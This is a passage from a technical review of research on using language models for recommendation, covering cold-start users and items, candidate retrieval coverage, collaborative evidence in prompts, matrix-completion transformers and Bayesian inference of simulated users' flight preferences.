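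Removing the review texts generally improved the zero-shot predictions. Ryu and Yanaka had found the opposite, but mostly with much larger models, which may be better at handling a five-star review that contains a complaint.

### What a new user can tell a model

The losses on electronics seem to conflict with Sanner's 2023 finding that recommendations from written descriptions were competitive with collaborative filtering. Part of the explanation is that Sanner's raters wrote about their tastes, while Zhao's models saw little more than the titles of recent items. Buying one cable reveals almost nothing about a new customer's tastes, but the customer could take a minute to describe what they are looking for.

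That cannot be the whole explanation, because PaLM also did about as well as collaborative filtering when given only five film titles. But people had chosen those films as favourites to represent their taste, so they were not simply their latest purchases. The two studies' film results are also closer than they first appear. With five films, Zhao's models scored 0.066 and 0.073, neither significantly different from collaborative filtering's 0.074. They did clearly worse only on electronics, where people buy what they need and one purchase may have little to do with the next.

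Settling the question would require collecting descriptions and histories of different lengths from the same people, and comparing the results with those of a good collaborative method. The closest study here is by Kusano et al., who gave models either a profile or between one and ten liked items, and had them rank 50 candidates, three of which were correct. The film profiles give only details such as age, gender and occupation, and the job profiles give education and sometimes work history, so neither kind describes a person's tastes. The study also has no collaborative baseline.

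| Recall@10 | Profile only (films, jobs) | One liked item (films, jobs, Amazon) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order (calculated) | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| BM25 | 0.315 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.311 | 0.433 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.114 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.392 | 0.514 |

Three models that compare texts as vectors, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B, significantly beat BM25 at ranking from profiles, unlike the four vector models mentioned earlier. Qwen3-Embedding-8B also beat GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 improved as the number of liked items rose to ten, but so did the best vector models, and it never caught up with them. Qwen3-8B, a chat model from the same family as Qwen3-Embedding-8B, did worse than chance from profiles, probably because many of its answers were unusable. So the text contained more useful information than the chat models used when asked for a ranking.

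Kusano et al. also report NDCG@10, on which GPT-4.1 scores lower than BM25, but those scores are hard to believe, so recall is the safer measure. On films, BM25 given only a profile found the right items about as often as chance, yet its NDCG@10 was 0.235, nearly twice what random order should give.

Profiles helped much more with jobs than with films. Given users' age, gender and occupation, GPT-4.1 placed 27% of the right films in its top ten, compared with 20% for random order. These traits are evidently weak predictors of which films someone will like.

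A language model may rely on them anyway. In *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models a single user trait, such as gender or nationality, and asked them to pick 20 items from a list of 500. They compared each result with the list for a user with no stated traits. On average, Gemma 3 4B's lists shared about 12 of 20 titles with this neutral list for films and about 17 for songs.

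The differences partly followed stereotypes. Action films made up 35% of the neutral user's list, 41% of a boy's and 15% of a girl's. The wording also mattered, with 32% for "a male" and 18% for "a female". A larger Gemma model gave the neutral user 91% Western films, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 500 films were Western. The overlap between lists would also mean more if Andre and colleagues had reported how much two neutral lists differ.

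When Andre and colleagues added that the user was an action film fan, the lists for most traits moved closer to the neutral one. This single stated preference reduced the influence of gender and other traits. The study did not measure whether anyone liked the recommendations, but it gives a reason to ask new users about their tastes instead of relying on their account details.

### A trial with real customers

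Zhao and colleagues built *CascadeRec* for a company that sells financial planning software. The system recommends reports, dashboards and planning models to analysts about 1,000 times a day. A cheap language model reranks the candidates for every request, and a simple rule sends a minority of requests to a more expensive procedure. None of the system's models are trained on customers' choices.

The company compared this system with its previous one, which reranked all requests in the same way. After more than a month, the new system had cut the cost of running the models by about 10%, though this figure includes the effect of other changes made at the same time. Zhao and colleagues had seen no loss of quality and do not claim a gain, but they give no figures because the results were still coming in.

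Both groups of customers got recommendations from language models, so the trial cannot show whether the models were better than the collaborative order or than nothing. It does show that spending less on the models did no visible harm. Reports and planning models contain much more text than a product title, so language models may be more useful for recommending them than for recommending electronics.

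For comparison, *Trinity* (2026) reports a five-day trial of a trained recommender designed for new users and new settings on Microsoft's MSN. People spent 5.6% more time on the products with the new recommender than with the existing system.

### Finding a new item before ranking it

New items are harder for collaborative filtering because folding in needs an item vector, which a new item doesn't have. In an industrial dataset used in *Reasoning to Rank* (2026), 56% of the right items never appeared in the training data, which is within the range Dong and colleagues found. Language models should have their best chance with these items.

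But a language model is too slow to score a whole catalogue, so another method has to find the item first. Dong and colleagues measured the two steps separately on art supplies, video games, news, films and restaurants. Coverage is the share of users for whom the right item is among the 200 candidates retrieved. Conditional recall is the share of those users for whom the reranker then puts it in the top ten. Multiplying the two gives the share of all users who get the right item in their top ten:

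end-to-end recall = coverage × conditional recall

In one test on films, the collaborative method LightGCN retrieved 200 candidates for each of 210 users (a number inferred from the percentages). The right film was among the candidates for 57 users, a coverage of 27.1%. LightGCN's own ranking put it in the top ten for 12 of those 57, a conditional recall of 21% and an end-to-end recall of 0.057. After an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reranked the candidates, the right film was in the top ten for only three users, so conditional recall fell to about 5% and end-to-end recall to 0.014.

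In this test, the language model did no better than a random ordering of the 200 candidates, which would also put the right film in the top ten 5% of the time. Even a perfect reranker could not have exceeded 27.1%.

The next table shows coverage for all users and the results of a separate test in which the right item was always among the candidates. The conventional column gives the best result from collaborative filtering or a combination of methods. The language model is the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

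| | Right items that were new | Coverage, best single method | Coverage, standard methods pooled | Recall@10 with item present, conventional | Recall@10 with item present, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art supplies | 35% | 4.6% | 13.3% | 25.2% | 14.1% |
| Video games | 70% | 4.7% | 14.4% | 23.3% | 21.1% |
| News | 91% | 4.6% | 9.4% | 9.3% | 16.9% |
| Films | 64% | 13.8% | 27.2% | 60.2% | 19.0% |
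| Restaurants | 32% | 22.9% | 52.2% | 27.4% | 8.9% |

The best single retrieval method found the right item for only 4.6% to 22.9% of users. For news, the best text-based method found about five times as many of the right articles as the best collaborative method, but it still missed more than 95% of the right articles. A person's reading history gives some evidence of which topics they like, but a news site may publish hundreds of articles on those topics.

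Pooling the candidates from all the standard methods raises coverage, because different methods find different items. But the pool is then much longer than 200, so Dong and colleagues trained a model to choose which candidates to keep, using each method's rankings along with facts such as an item's popularity and the length of its text. The model beat each individual method in all five domains, but reached only 6.1% to 24.3%.

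For new items alone, the trained combination covered 6% of the right news articles, about 2% of the restaurants and games, under 1% of the art supplies and none of the films. So new items, for which a language model should be most useful, almost never reach it. When Dong and colleagues gave new items five times as much weight in training, coverage of new restaurants rose from 2% to 12%, while coverage of familiar ones fell from 38% to 34%.

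### When the item is guaranteed to be there

When the right item was always present, the larger language model beat the conventional methods only on news. News had the most new items and the fewest useful records, so this result fits the claim about scarce records. The model came within about two percentage points of the conventional methods on video games, where 70% of the right items were new, but was far behind on restaurants and art supplies, where most of the right items already had records.

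Films do not fit this pattern, and the conventional score of 60.2% looks too high. If 64% of the right films had no earlier ratings, a method that relies on ratings should miss nearly all of those and could not score much above 36%. Text-matching methods did poorly on films, so they probably do not explain the difference. Perhaps the average underweighted new films, or the candidate lists somehow revealed the right film. Either way, this row is poor evidence about new films.

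The 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion-parameter one in every domain except films. On news, its recall was nearly twice as high (16.9% against 8.9%). Models as strong as GPT-6 Sol might close more of the gap.

The choice of wrong answers also changes the comparison. When Dong and colleagues drew popular items more often as wrong answers, the language model overtook the collaborative method on games, and the gap on restaurants shrank from 7.4 percentage points to 1.0. New or little-known items have few records, so a collaborative method tends to rank popular wrong answers above them. Random wrong answers hide this weakness because they are mostly obscure items.

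The choice of right answers to test affects how a language model compares with conventional methods. Dong and colleagues first used a sample with a higher share of rare kinds of case than ordinary use has. On art supplies, the smaller model was 7.5 points behind the best conventional method. When they weighted the cases by how common they are in ordinary use, the gap grew to 15.8 points. A study that deliberately collects difficult cases can therefore make a language model look more competitive than it would be in ordinary use.

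These choices matter less in the full process, where the candidates come from real retrieval methods. End-to-end recall with the smaller language model was at most 1.4% in every domain. In a larger test on 1,000 restaurant users, reranking LightGCN's candidates moved the right restaurant out of the top ten for 37 people and into it for six. A small conventional ranking model trained on past choices improved the order of the trained combination's candidates in all five domains. The language model did not significantly improve the order in any domain and made it significantly worse for restaurants and art supplies.

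### Adding collaborative evidence to the prompt

If language models lack collaborative signal, an obvious remedy is to add it to the prompt. Dong and colleagues told the model how highly LightGCN ranked each candidate and which items people often chose together. They also added a bonus to the scores of less popular items. Together, these changes improved results considerably on their sample, so they measured the effect of each one.

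| Change in Recall@10, percentage points | Evidence in the prompt | Bonus for less popular items |
|---|---|---|
| Art supplies | −6.5 | +17.0 |
| Video games | −1.7 | +20.8 |
| News | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Films | −14.8 | +1.0 |
| Restaurants | −4.1 | +15.9 |

The evidence helped only on news, and only slightly. Nearly all the improvement came from the bonus, which is simple arithmetic and needs no language model. The bonus worked because an unusually large share of the right answers in the sample had few or no records. With a realistic share, the improvement disappeared except for a marginal gain on news.

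The evidence may have done harm because LightGCN ranks new items low, since nobody has chosen them yet, and a model that relies on this ranking will move them down. The test covered only one way of presenting collaborative signal, with an 8-billion-parameter model, so it does not rule out others.

### A small reranker that did worse than chance

*CascadeRec* and Dong et al. both cite *Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems* (Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii, 2026), a study of film recommendations. Despite its title, the study tested a cross-encoder rather than a chat model. A cross-encoder is a small network that reads a query and a text together and returns one relevance score. This one had 22 million parameters, and its developers had trained it to match web searches with passages.

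Ranking films by popularity put at least one film they liked in the top ten for 26.8% of users, compared with 2.3% for random picks and 0.8% for the cross-encoder. Across 500 users, the cross-encoder ranked only three different films first, and one of them came first for nearly half of the users. It scored films people liked barely higher than films they did not. The model was trained on web searches, and apparently learned little from them that helps predict taste in films.

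Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii mainly blame the retrieval step, which found 10.9% of the liked films within 200 candidates, compared with 60.9% for their three baselines. The baseline figure cannot be right for all three, because one picks films at random from a catalogue of 49,157, and 200 random picks should find about 0.4% of the liked films. The baselines also have exactly the same coverage, although they order the films in completely different ways. The study is consistent with Dong's results on coverage, but its baseline figures are too unreliable to confirm them.

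### Items that are new to the model as well

Researchers can make an item new to a recommender by deleting its records. *ItemRAG* (2025) did this for the items that were the correct recommendations for 1,000 users, and the accuracy of its language-model method fell by only about 1% on average. This is an advantage over collaborative filtering, which cannot recommend an item without records, but the study compared only language-model methods under these conditions. The model's original training data may also have included text about those items, so deleting their records did not necessarily make them new to the model.

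A test at Netflix avoided this problem by using titles that launched after the language model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, had finished training (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *LLM Reasoning for Cold-Start Item Recommendation*). The researchers gave the model a user's viewing history and 50 candidates. Forty came from Netflix's own ranking system, and the other ten were new titles, including the one the user had played.

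Netflix does not publish absolute scores, so the results only compare ways of prompting the model. When the model was given two solved examples and summarized the user's interests before reasoning about the candidates, its first choice was right 11% more often than when it recommended a title directly. For plays of content the user had not seen before, the paper's text reports a 22.6% improvement, but its table implies about 7%.

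In *CascadeRec*, extra reasoning did not help, perhaps because the models had only one to five titles to reason about. The Netflix model had a viewing history to summarize and details such as each candidate's genre and launch date. Some of its improvement may also have come from the solved examples rather than from reasoning.

Li, Wang and colleagues also state that a model trained on thousands of Netflix viewing records beat Netflix's production system by up to 8% on familiar titles when they counted only plays of content that was new to the user. When they counted all plays of familiar titles, the production system was far ahead. They do not report how the production system ranks the new titles.

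## Giving the model other people's ratings

A language model given only one person's history can't do collaborative filtering in the strict sense unless it learned patterns across users from its training text. But researchers can put other people's ratings in the prompt and ask the model to find the pattern in them. Sanner's few-shot prompts included ratings from three other people. Dong and colleagues added collaborative evidence to their prompts, but it helped only on news. Neither study put part of an actual rating table in the prompt.

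### Ratings written into the prompt

Pouryousef and Montazeralghaem (2025), in *What LLMs Miss in Recommendations*, ran that test on MovieLens 100K, which has 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. They hid a fifth of each user's ratings and asked one of OpenAI's GPT models to name ten films the user had not seen. The prompt contained the user's remaining ratings and ratings from the most similar users. A suggestion counted as correct if it was one of the hidden films.

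The example prompts identify films only by number, so the model could not use knowledge of their content. The researchers had also renumbered the users and films, which would have made memorized records hard to use. This is therefore close to a pure test of collaborative filtering.

To find similar users, Pouryousef and Montazeralghaem treated each user's row of the table as a vector, with a 0 for every film the user had not rated, and computed the cosine of the angle between two rows. This means multiplying the rows entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the lengths of both vectors.

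In the table from the first section, Dev gave *Alien* a 5 and *Heat* a 1, so Dev's row is (5, 1, 0, 0). Ana's is (5, 2, 1, 5). The products add up to 5 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 27, and the rows' lengths are √26 and √55, so the similarity is 27 / (5.10 × 7.42) = 0.71. Ben's similarity to Dev is 0.61, and Carla's is 0.29. A prompt with room for two similar users would include Ana and Ben.

Treating blanks as zeros makes the measure depend heavily on which films people rated, not only on how much they liked them. Someone who had rated only *Alien* and *Heat*, and given both a 1, would score 0.83 and count as more like Dev than Ana is. That may not matter much here, because the test also rewards naming films that the user rated, whatever the rating.

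The researchers wrote the similar users' ratings into the prompt in four ways.

| Prompt | Ratings from similar users | NDCG as more users were added |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | All films, including those the target user had already rated | Tended to fall |
| Sorted | Unseen films only, pooled into liked, neutral and disliked | Tended to fall |
| Reasoning | Unseen films only, listed user by user, with an instruction to reason from the patterns | Rose |
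| Reasoning with popularity | The same, plus each film's average rating and number of ratings | Rose |

The reasoning prompts also worked better as they included more of each similar user's ratings, from 25% to 100%. Pouryousef and Montazeralghaem report that these prompts beat matrix factorization, while the plainer ones often did worse than it. The abstract's statement that language models often fall short of matrix factorization applies only to the plain prompts.

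They attribute the improvement to structure, but unlike the raw prompt, the reasoning prompt leaves out films the user had seen and asks the model to reason. Leaving out seen films can't be the whole explanation, because the sorted prompt did that too and its results still got worse. The sorted prompt seems to lose the number of similar users who liked each film. In the printed example, it lists each film once under "liked", whether one similar user liked it or five did, so adding users makes the list longer without showing which films are the strongest candidates. The user-by-user list keeps the repetitions. The raw prompt keeps them too, but mixes them with ratings of films the model must not recommend.

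### How much the search had already done

Before the model reads anything, ordinary software has compared the user with all 942 others and discarded most of them. This is the first half of an old collaborative filtering method called nearest neighbours. The second half averages or counts the ratings of the remaining users. In Dev's case, Ana and Ben both gave *Paddington* 5, and they gave *Notting Hill* 1 and 2, so choosing between the films only requires comparing averages of 5 and 1.5.

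Language models may find it harder to identify similar users than similar items. In *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025), a benchmark of models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2 generation, the best models picked the most similar user first 29% of the time, compared with 55% for the most similar item.

Pouryousef and Montazeralghaem did not compare the model with a simple count of the neighbours' ratings, so their result does not show whether the model added anything to the search. They also had no popularity baseline, although one of their prompts included each film's popularity. Matrix factorization may be a weak baseline here. If it was trained to predict ratings, as is usual, it can rank an obscure film first because the few people who saw the film loved it, whereas most of the hidden films are ones that many people rated. However, the researchers chose its settings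 by its score on the test ratings, which favours it.

They also split users at the median number of ratings and tested 350 from each half. The language model did better on the less active "cold" users, and matrix factorization did better on the "hot" ones. This looks like more evidence that language models help most where records are scarce, but none of the cold users were new. MovieLens 100K includes only people who rated at least 20 films, so even the cold users generally had about 16 or more known ratings.

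The scores for the two halves are hard to compare because the lists of hidden films differ in length. According to Pouryousef and Montazeralghaem, a cold user may have only two or three hidden films, and a hot user 20 to 30. Their hit score is the number of correct suggestions divided by ten, which favours hot users, although they suggest that the shorter lists made cold users' films easier to hit. A user with three hidden films can't score above 0.3, and ten random guesses will on average find more of 25 hidden films than of three. Random guesses also tend to get a higher NDCG when more films are hidden, although each hit then counts for less.

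So matrix factorization's higher scores for hot users may result partly from arithmetic, but that doesn't explain why the language model scores higher for cold users. Perhaps people with few ratings have mostly rated famous films, which the similar users have rated too.

### Attaching the evidence to the wrong items

Researchers can check whether a model uses other people's choices by attaching those choices to the wrong items. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evidence Diet* with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that ranked ten Amazon books, or ten films and TV shows. They had fine-tuned the model on the choices of 2,000 book buyers, so it was not zero-shot.

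A candidate was "linked" if some other user had chosen both it and something in the target user's history. The prompt either listed each link or gave counts for each candidate. For example, if Ana and Ben each bought a candidate and two books from the target user's history, the candidate's counts would be two users and four links. The table shows the results when the nine wrong candidates were chosen at random.

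| NDCG@5 | Books | Films and TV |
|---|---|---|
| History only | 0.665 | 0.667 |
| History and a list of links | 0.682 | 0.698 |
| History and counts | 0.691 | 0.706 |
| History and counts, attached to the wrong candidates | 0.647 | 0.647 |
| History only, plus a fixed bonus for linked candidates | 0.695 | 0.707 |

Correct counts improved the rankings, and misplaced counts made them worse than no counts, so the model was clearly using the records. Counts also worked slightly better than the links themselves. But the method in the last row matched the best prompt without giving the model any collaborative evidence. The model scored the candidates from the history alone, and a formula then added the same bonus to every candidate with at least one link.

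A fixed bonus for linked candidates can't separate two of them. To test whether the model can, Hu and colleagues trained versions of it on prompts with counts and looked at the 141 book cases and 104 film cases in which the right item and at least one rival were linked. Swapping the counts among linked candidates lowered NDCG@5 by 0.041 for books and 0.033 for films. In a further test on 274 new book buyers, the right book outranked a linked rival 73% of the time with correct counts and 67% with swapped ones. So the model can use the size of a count, not only whether there is one.

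Even in these cases, Hu and colleagues got better results by adding the counts to the model's scores with a formula than by giving the model the counts as text. NDCG@5 was 0.054 higher on books and 0.039 higher on films. These cases are a small minority, and across all cases the difference was close to zero.

The study suggests another reason why Pouryousef and Montazeralghaem's raw prompts got worse as they grew. Adding unrelated catalogue text to a prompt cut the share of users for whom the model ranked the right book first from 44.8% to 38.7%, although nearly all of its answers were still valid rankings. Irrelevant ratings may distract a model in the same way. *LLMs as Better Recommenders with Natural Language Collaborative Signals* (2025) notes that many similar users' records don't help, and has the model assess which ones do. *RRCM* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train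 a model to look up collaborative evidence, so its method is not zero-shot.

### Adding the evidence after the model has finished

In *Training-Free LLM-Based Recommendation with Post-LLM Item Refinement Using Collaborative Signals*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) keep collaborative evidence out of the prompt. They argue that a language model can infer that someone wants a soccer uniform, but not which of many similar uniforms that person will buy. Their method, CoRRe, has the model describe the person's interests, then uses other people's purchases to choose among the matching products.

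GPT-5.2 reads a purchase history and writes a profile of what the person is likely to want next. A separate model turns the profile and each product title into vectors. CoRRe then adjusts the product vectors in two steps.

The first step moves products that people buy together closer to each other. If A_ij is the number of people who bought both i and j, and d_i is the sum of these numbers for product i, the new vector for i is a mixture of its title vector e_i and a weighted sum of other products' vectors:

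λe_i + (1 − λ) Σ_j (A_ij / √(d_i d_j)) e_j

CoRRe scales the result to length 1. In the second step, it multiplies the vector by p_i^α, where p_i is the number of people who bought the product. With α = 0.1, a product with 1,000 buyers gets a vector about 1.6 times as long as one with ten. Finally, CoRRe takes the dot product of each product's vector and the profile's vector, as in matrix factorization, and ranks the products by this score.

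Kim and colleagues tested this on 1,000 users in each of three Amazon categories and ranked the whole catalogue. RLMRec is a trained recommender that combines a language model's output with collaborative signal.

| NDCG@10 | Sports | Toys | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.0206 | 0.0151 | 0.0139 |
| LightGCN's top ten, reordered by GPT-5.2 | 0.0156 | 0.0147 | 0.0136 |
| The same, with ItemRAG evidence in the prompt | 0.0158 | 0.0139 | 0.0107 |
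| RLMRec | 0.0229 | 0.0221 | 0.0180 |
| Matching titles only | 0.0111 | 0.0206 | 0.0097 |
| Matching GPT-5.2's profile | 0.0095 | 0.0186 | 0.0050 |
| The same, with ItemRAG evidence in the prompt | 0.0082 | 0.0215 | 0.0058 |
| CoRRe | 0.0258 | 0.0264 | 0.0147 |
| CoRRe without co-purchases | 0.0180 | 0.0244 | 0.0082 |
| CoRRe without popularity | 0.0104 | 0.0217 | 0.0057 |

ItemRAG, which adds collaborative evidence to the prompt, gave GPT-5.2 little or no help, while CoRRe scored more than twice as high as the plain profile on sports and beauty products. By the same measure, CoRRe narrowly beat every trained method on sports and toys. On sports, it put the right product in the top ten for about 45 of the 1,000 users, compared with 40 for RLMRec, a gap that could be due to chance. The reordering results depend on even fewer people, since LightGCN's top ten contained the right product for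 only 26 to 33 users per category.

Most of CoRRe's improvement depends on popularity, so part of the gain isn't personalized. On sports, co-purchase data alone raised the plain profile's score only slightly, from 0.0095 to 0.0104. Popularity alone raised it to 0.0180, and the two together raised it to 0.0258.

It's also unclear whether the language model helps. Matching on titles alone did better than matching on GPT-5.2's profiles in all three categories. Kim and colleagues do not report results for a version of CoRRe that adjusts the product vectors in the same way but matches them to the titles in the user's history instead of a written profile. That version might do just as well.

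"Training-free" here means that nobody updates a model's weights. CoRRe still needs everyone's purchase records, and Kim and colleagues used some of those records to choose λ and α. The popularity step also rules out brand-new products. If nobody has bought a product, p_i is 0, so its vector and its score for every user are also 0.

### Replacing the words with learned vectors

Counts and lists are a clumsy way to describe what matrix factorization learns. In *Do LLMs Benefit from User and Item Embeddings in Recommendation Tasks?*, Hossain, Feng and colleagues (2026) fed its vectors into a language model instead. A language model turns each piece of text into a vector before processing it, so they put vectors for the user and items where the vectors for their names would have gone. The language model couldn't use matrix factorization vectors as they were, so two small networks, one for users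 and one for items, were trained to convert them.

The researchers first trained these translators while leaving the language model, OpenLLaMA-3B, unchanged, then fine-tuned the whole system. The method therefore uses other people's choices twice, to compute the vectors and to train the model to use them.

| NDCG@10 | Amazon beauty | Last.fm | MovieLens-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best conventional recommender | 0.032 | 0.039 | 0.123 |
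| Llama fine-tuned on item codes | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.059 |
| Vectors, only the translators trained | 0.034 | 0.023 | 0.057 |
| Vectors, language model fine-tuned too | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.094 |

After full fine-tuning, the model with vectors scored much higher than the one with item codes on all three datasets. With only the translators trained, the vectors helped on beauty products and music but not on films. The final version beat the best conventional recommender only on beauty products.

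Hossain and colleagues represented items in their text-only models as codes, without titles or descriptions, so the models had almost no content knowledge to use. Their conclusion that language models do poorly with text alone is therefore too broad. The comparison shows that a code written as text is a poor substitute for a learned vector, but it doesn't measure how well a title or description would work.

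The researchers did not compare the final model with the matrix factorization that produced the vectors, so it is unclear how much the language model adds. The beauty result also needs checking. Given only a user's vector, the final model scored 0.051, more than twice the best conventional score of 0.025 on that task, and adding the user's history raised it only to 0.056. This would be impressive if the vectors came only from earlier purchases, but in describing the method, the researchers do not say whether they removed the hidden items before computing the vectors. Leaving those items in could produce the same pattern.

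### A transformer trained on tables of numbers

These difficulties could come from the transformer architecture that language models use, or from training it on text. In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer without any text. Their model, MatrixFormer, fills in the missing numbers in a table.

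MatrixFormer has 78 million parameters, far fewer than the chat models in these studies. It learned from more than a million artificial tables with some entries hidden. The researchers made many of these tables by multiplying random row and column vectors, as matrix factorization multiplies learned ones. Later training added artificial rating tables in which more than 90% of the cells were blank. MatrixFormer can fill in a real table without further training.

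In a transformer, a mechanism called attention lets each part of the input draw on other parts. MatrixFormer applies it first along the rows and then down the columns. For Dev's missing rating of *Paddington*, the row holds Dev's other ratings and the column holds other people's ratings of *Paddington*. After several rounds, information from the whole table can reach the blank cell. On artificial tables with the simplest patterns, Saha and colleagues recovered the row vectors almost perfectly from MatrixFormer's internal values, although the model had never been given those vectors.

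On MovieLens 100K, with 80% of the ratings visible, MatrixFormer's average error per user was 0.893 stars (RMSE), the lowest of the methods compared. On a small set of Netflix ratings, its error was 0.867, slightly higher than the 0.862 for matrix factorization with user and item averages. Saha and colleagues say that overall it tied with the best earlier methods.

MatrixFormer's software first estimates the overall average rating and how far each user and film departs from it, and the network predicts only the remainder. As the *Titanic* example showed, such averages account for much of the variation in ratings, but Saha and colleagues do not report how accurate the averages are without the network. They also used some real ratings from both datasets, though not the test ratings, to choose between versions of the model. They did not test rankings or hold out whole users, so the results are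 little evidence of how well the model would recommend to someone new.

Even so, MatrixFormer can use a table it was never trained on, which is the task GPT was given in the prompts. It also did better with more users. When an earlier version was given all 9,976 Netflix users at once instead of 2,000, its error fell from 0.934 to 0.907. Pouryousef and Montazeralghaem's raw prompts, by contrast, gave worse results as users were added, even at far smaller numbers.

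A model that reads everything as one long sequence, as a language model does, can learn to fill gaps in a table without the row-and-column design. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, had already trained a small BERT to do this with seven-by-seven tables. For about 15,000 training steps, it only copied the known numbers and put values near zero in the gaps. Then its error dropped suddenly, and parts of its attention had come to focus on the same row or column as the missing number. It ended up more accurate than a standard mathematical method for the problem.

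So the transformer architecture does not prevent collaborative filtering. Language models more likely struggle because training on text gives them little practice at filling in rating tables, and because a prompt usually contains only a few rows of one. This evidence is indirect, since Gopalani and colleagues' tables were tiny and 70% full, while about 5% of the cells were visible in the MovieLens test, and MatrixFormer differs from a chat model in much more than its training data. A better test would give the same block of ratings to MatrixFormer, a chat model and a simple nearest-neighbour count. The block could include all of MovieLens 100K, since 80,000 ratings written as text would take roughly half a million word pieces, which some current models can read at once.

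## Simulated users whose preferences are known

When a recommender fails to predict a film withheld from a person's recorded ratings, it may have misjudged the person, or the remaining ratings may have held too little information. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by inventing the users. If they set a user's preferences and generate choices from them with a fixed rule, they can calculate how much the choices reveal and compare a language model's inference with the best one possible from those choices. They can also test one user on hundreds of new choices, and an invented user has no earlier records that a model could have memorized.

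### What a request reveals beyond the choice

Suppose a traveller says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", which is also the most expensive one on offer. The choice alone suggests that the traveller likes JetBlue, expensive flights, or both. The wording makes the airline the likelier reason, because the traveller could have said "the expensive flight" instead. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a program that makes this inference.

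The program assumes that people choose their words for two purposes, to get the right flight now and to say what they like in general. If θ stands for the person's preferences and u for the words, the probability of the words is

P(u | θ) = α · P_action(u | θ) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | θ)

The action term is high for words that pick out the person's best flight from those on offer, and the reward term is high for words that describe the person's preferences. With α = 1, the person cares only about today's booking. The program then favours the preferences that would have made the person's words likely.

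Lin and colleagues paired paid workers for a flight-booking game. One player received a hidden set of preferences over eight flight features and described the flight they wanted. The other had to book it, and earned more points for booking later flights correctly without asking for another description. The 813 games produced 2,568 messages. Messages such as "anything but american" are much more useful for predicting the player's later choices than ones such as "i like the flight that is $64", which give almost no information about the next trip.

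The full program was a relative 12% more accurate than versions that used the words only to identify a flight. The program was trained on the game's own messages, so the result isn't evidence of zero-shot ability. But it shows that a log of bookings omits information about taste that the original requests contained. The Reddit film requests showed a similar pattern, with models doing far worse without the wording than without the titles.

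### Updating a belief about a user

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) have language models infer a simulated user's preferences from the user's choices alone. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights with their departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, and the user then says which flight they prefer. After each round, the researchers test the model on 100 new sets of three flights without telling it the answers.

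A user's preferences are four numbers, one for each feature. Each is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and a negative number means the user wants less of that feature. Feature values range from 0 to 1. The user multiplies each feature's value by the preference for it, adds up the products, and picks the flight with the highest total. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one who is indifferent to every feature.

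For comparison, Qiu and colleagues wrote a program called the Bayesian Assistant, which keeps a probability for each of the 624 users. All of them start out equally likely. After each choice, the program applies Bayes' rule:

P(θ | choice) = P(choice | θ) · P(θ) / P(choice)

The prior, P(θ), is the probability of a set of preferences θ before the round. P(choice | θ) is 1 if a user with those preferences would have picked that flight and 0 if not. P(choice) is the sum of P(choice | θ) · P(θ) over all possible sets of preferences, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

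A simple example has only price and duration, and three possible users. The saver has preferences (−1, 0), the hurried user (0, −1) and the balanced user (−1, −1).

| | Price | Duration | Saver's total | Hurried user's total | Balanced user's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight A | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Flight B | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Flight C | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −1.4 |

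The user picks flight A. The saver and the balanced user would both pick A, but the hurried user would pick B. Each had a prior of 1/3, so the probability of picking A is 1/3 + 1/3 + 0 = 2/3. The saver's new probability is (1 × 1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2, the balanced user's is also 1/2, and the hurried user's is 0.

For its next recommendation, the program averages the preferences of the remaining users, weighted by their probabilities, which gives (−1, −0.5). Suppose the new flights are D (price 0.1, duration 0.9), E (0.3, 0.2) and F (0.8, 0.1). Their totals are −0.55, −0.40 and −0.85, so the program recommends E. A balanced user would also pick E, but a saver would pick D. If the user picks D, the recommendation was wrong, though the first choice contained no information that could have prevented the error. The program can now identify the user as the saver.

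Even perfect inference leaves some doubt after five rounds. Five choices among three flights can turn out in 3⁵ = 243 ways, but the 624 users have 544 distinct tastes. (The other 80 only repeat a taste at half strength, as when someone with −0.5 for everything always chooses the same flight as someone with −1 for everything.)

### Accuracy after one round and after five

| Correct flight (%) | After round 1 | After round 5 |
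|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33 | 33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

Most of the language models learned little from the four extra choices. The exception, Llama 3 70B, gained 13 points, more than people did, but only matched the score the Bayesian Assistant had reached after a single choice. The human figures come from 720 people, who each played the assistant for one of 48 simulated users. They often recommended the cheapest flight when they had little evidence.

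The Bayesian Assistant's 81% is probably slightly below the highest possible score. The assistant recommends the flight with the best average total, but it is scored on how often its recommendation matches the user's choice. It could do slightly better by recommending the flight that most of the remaining users would pick.

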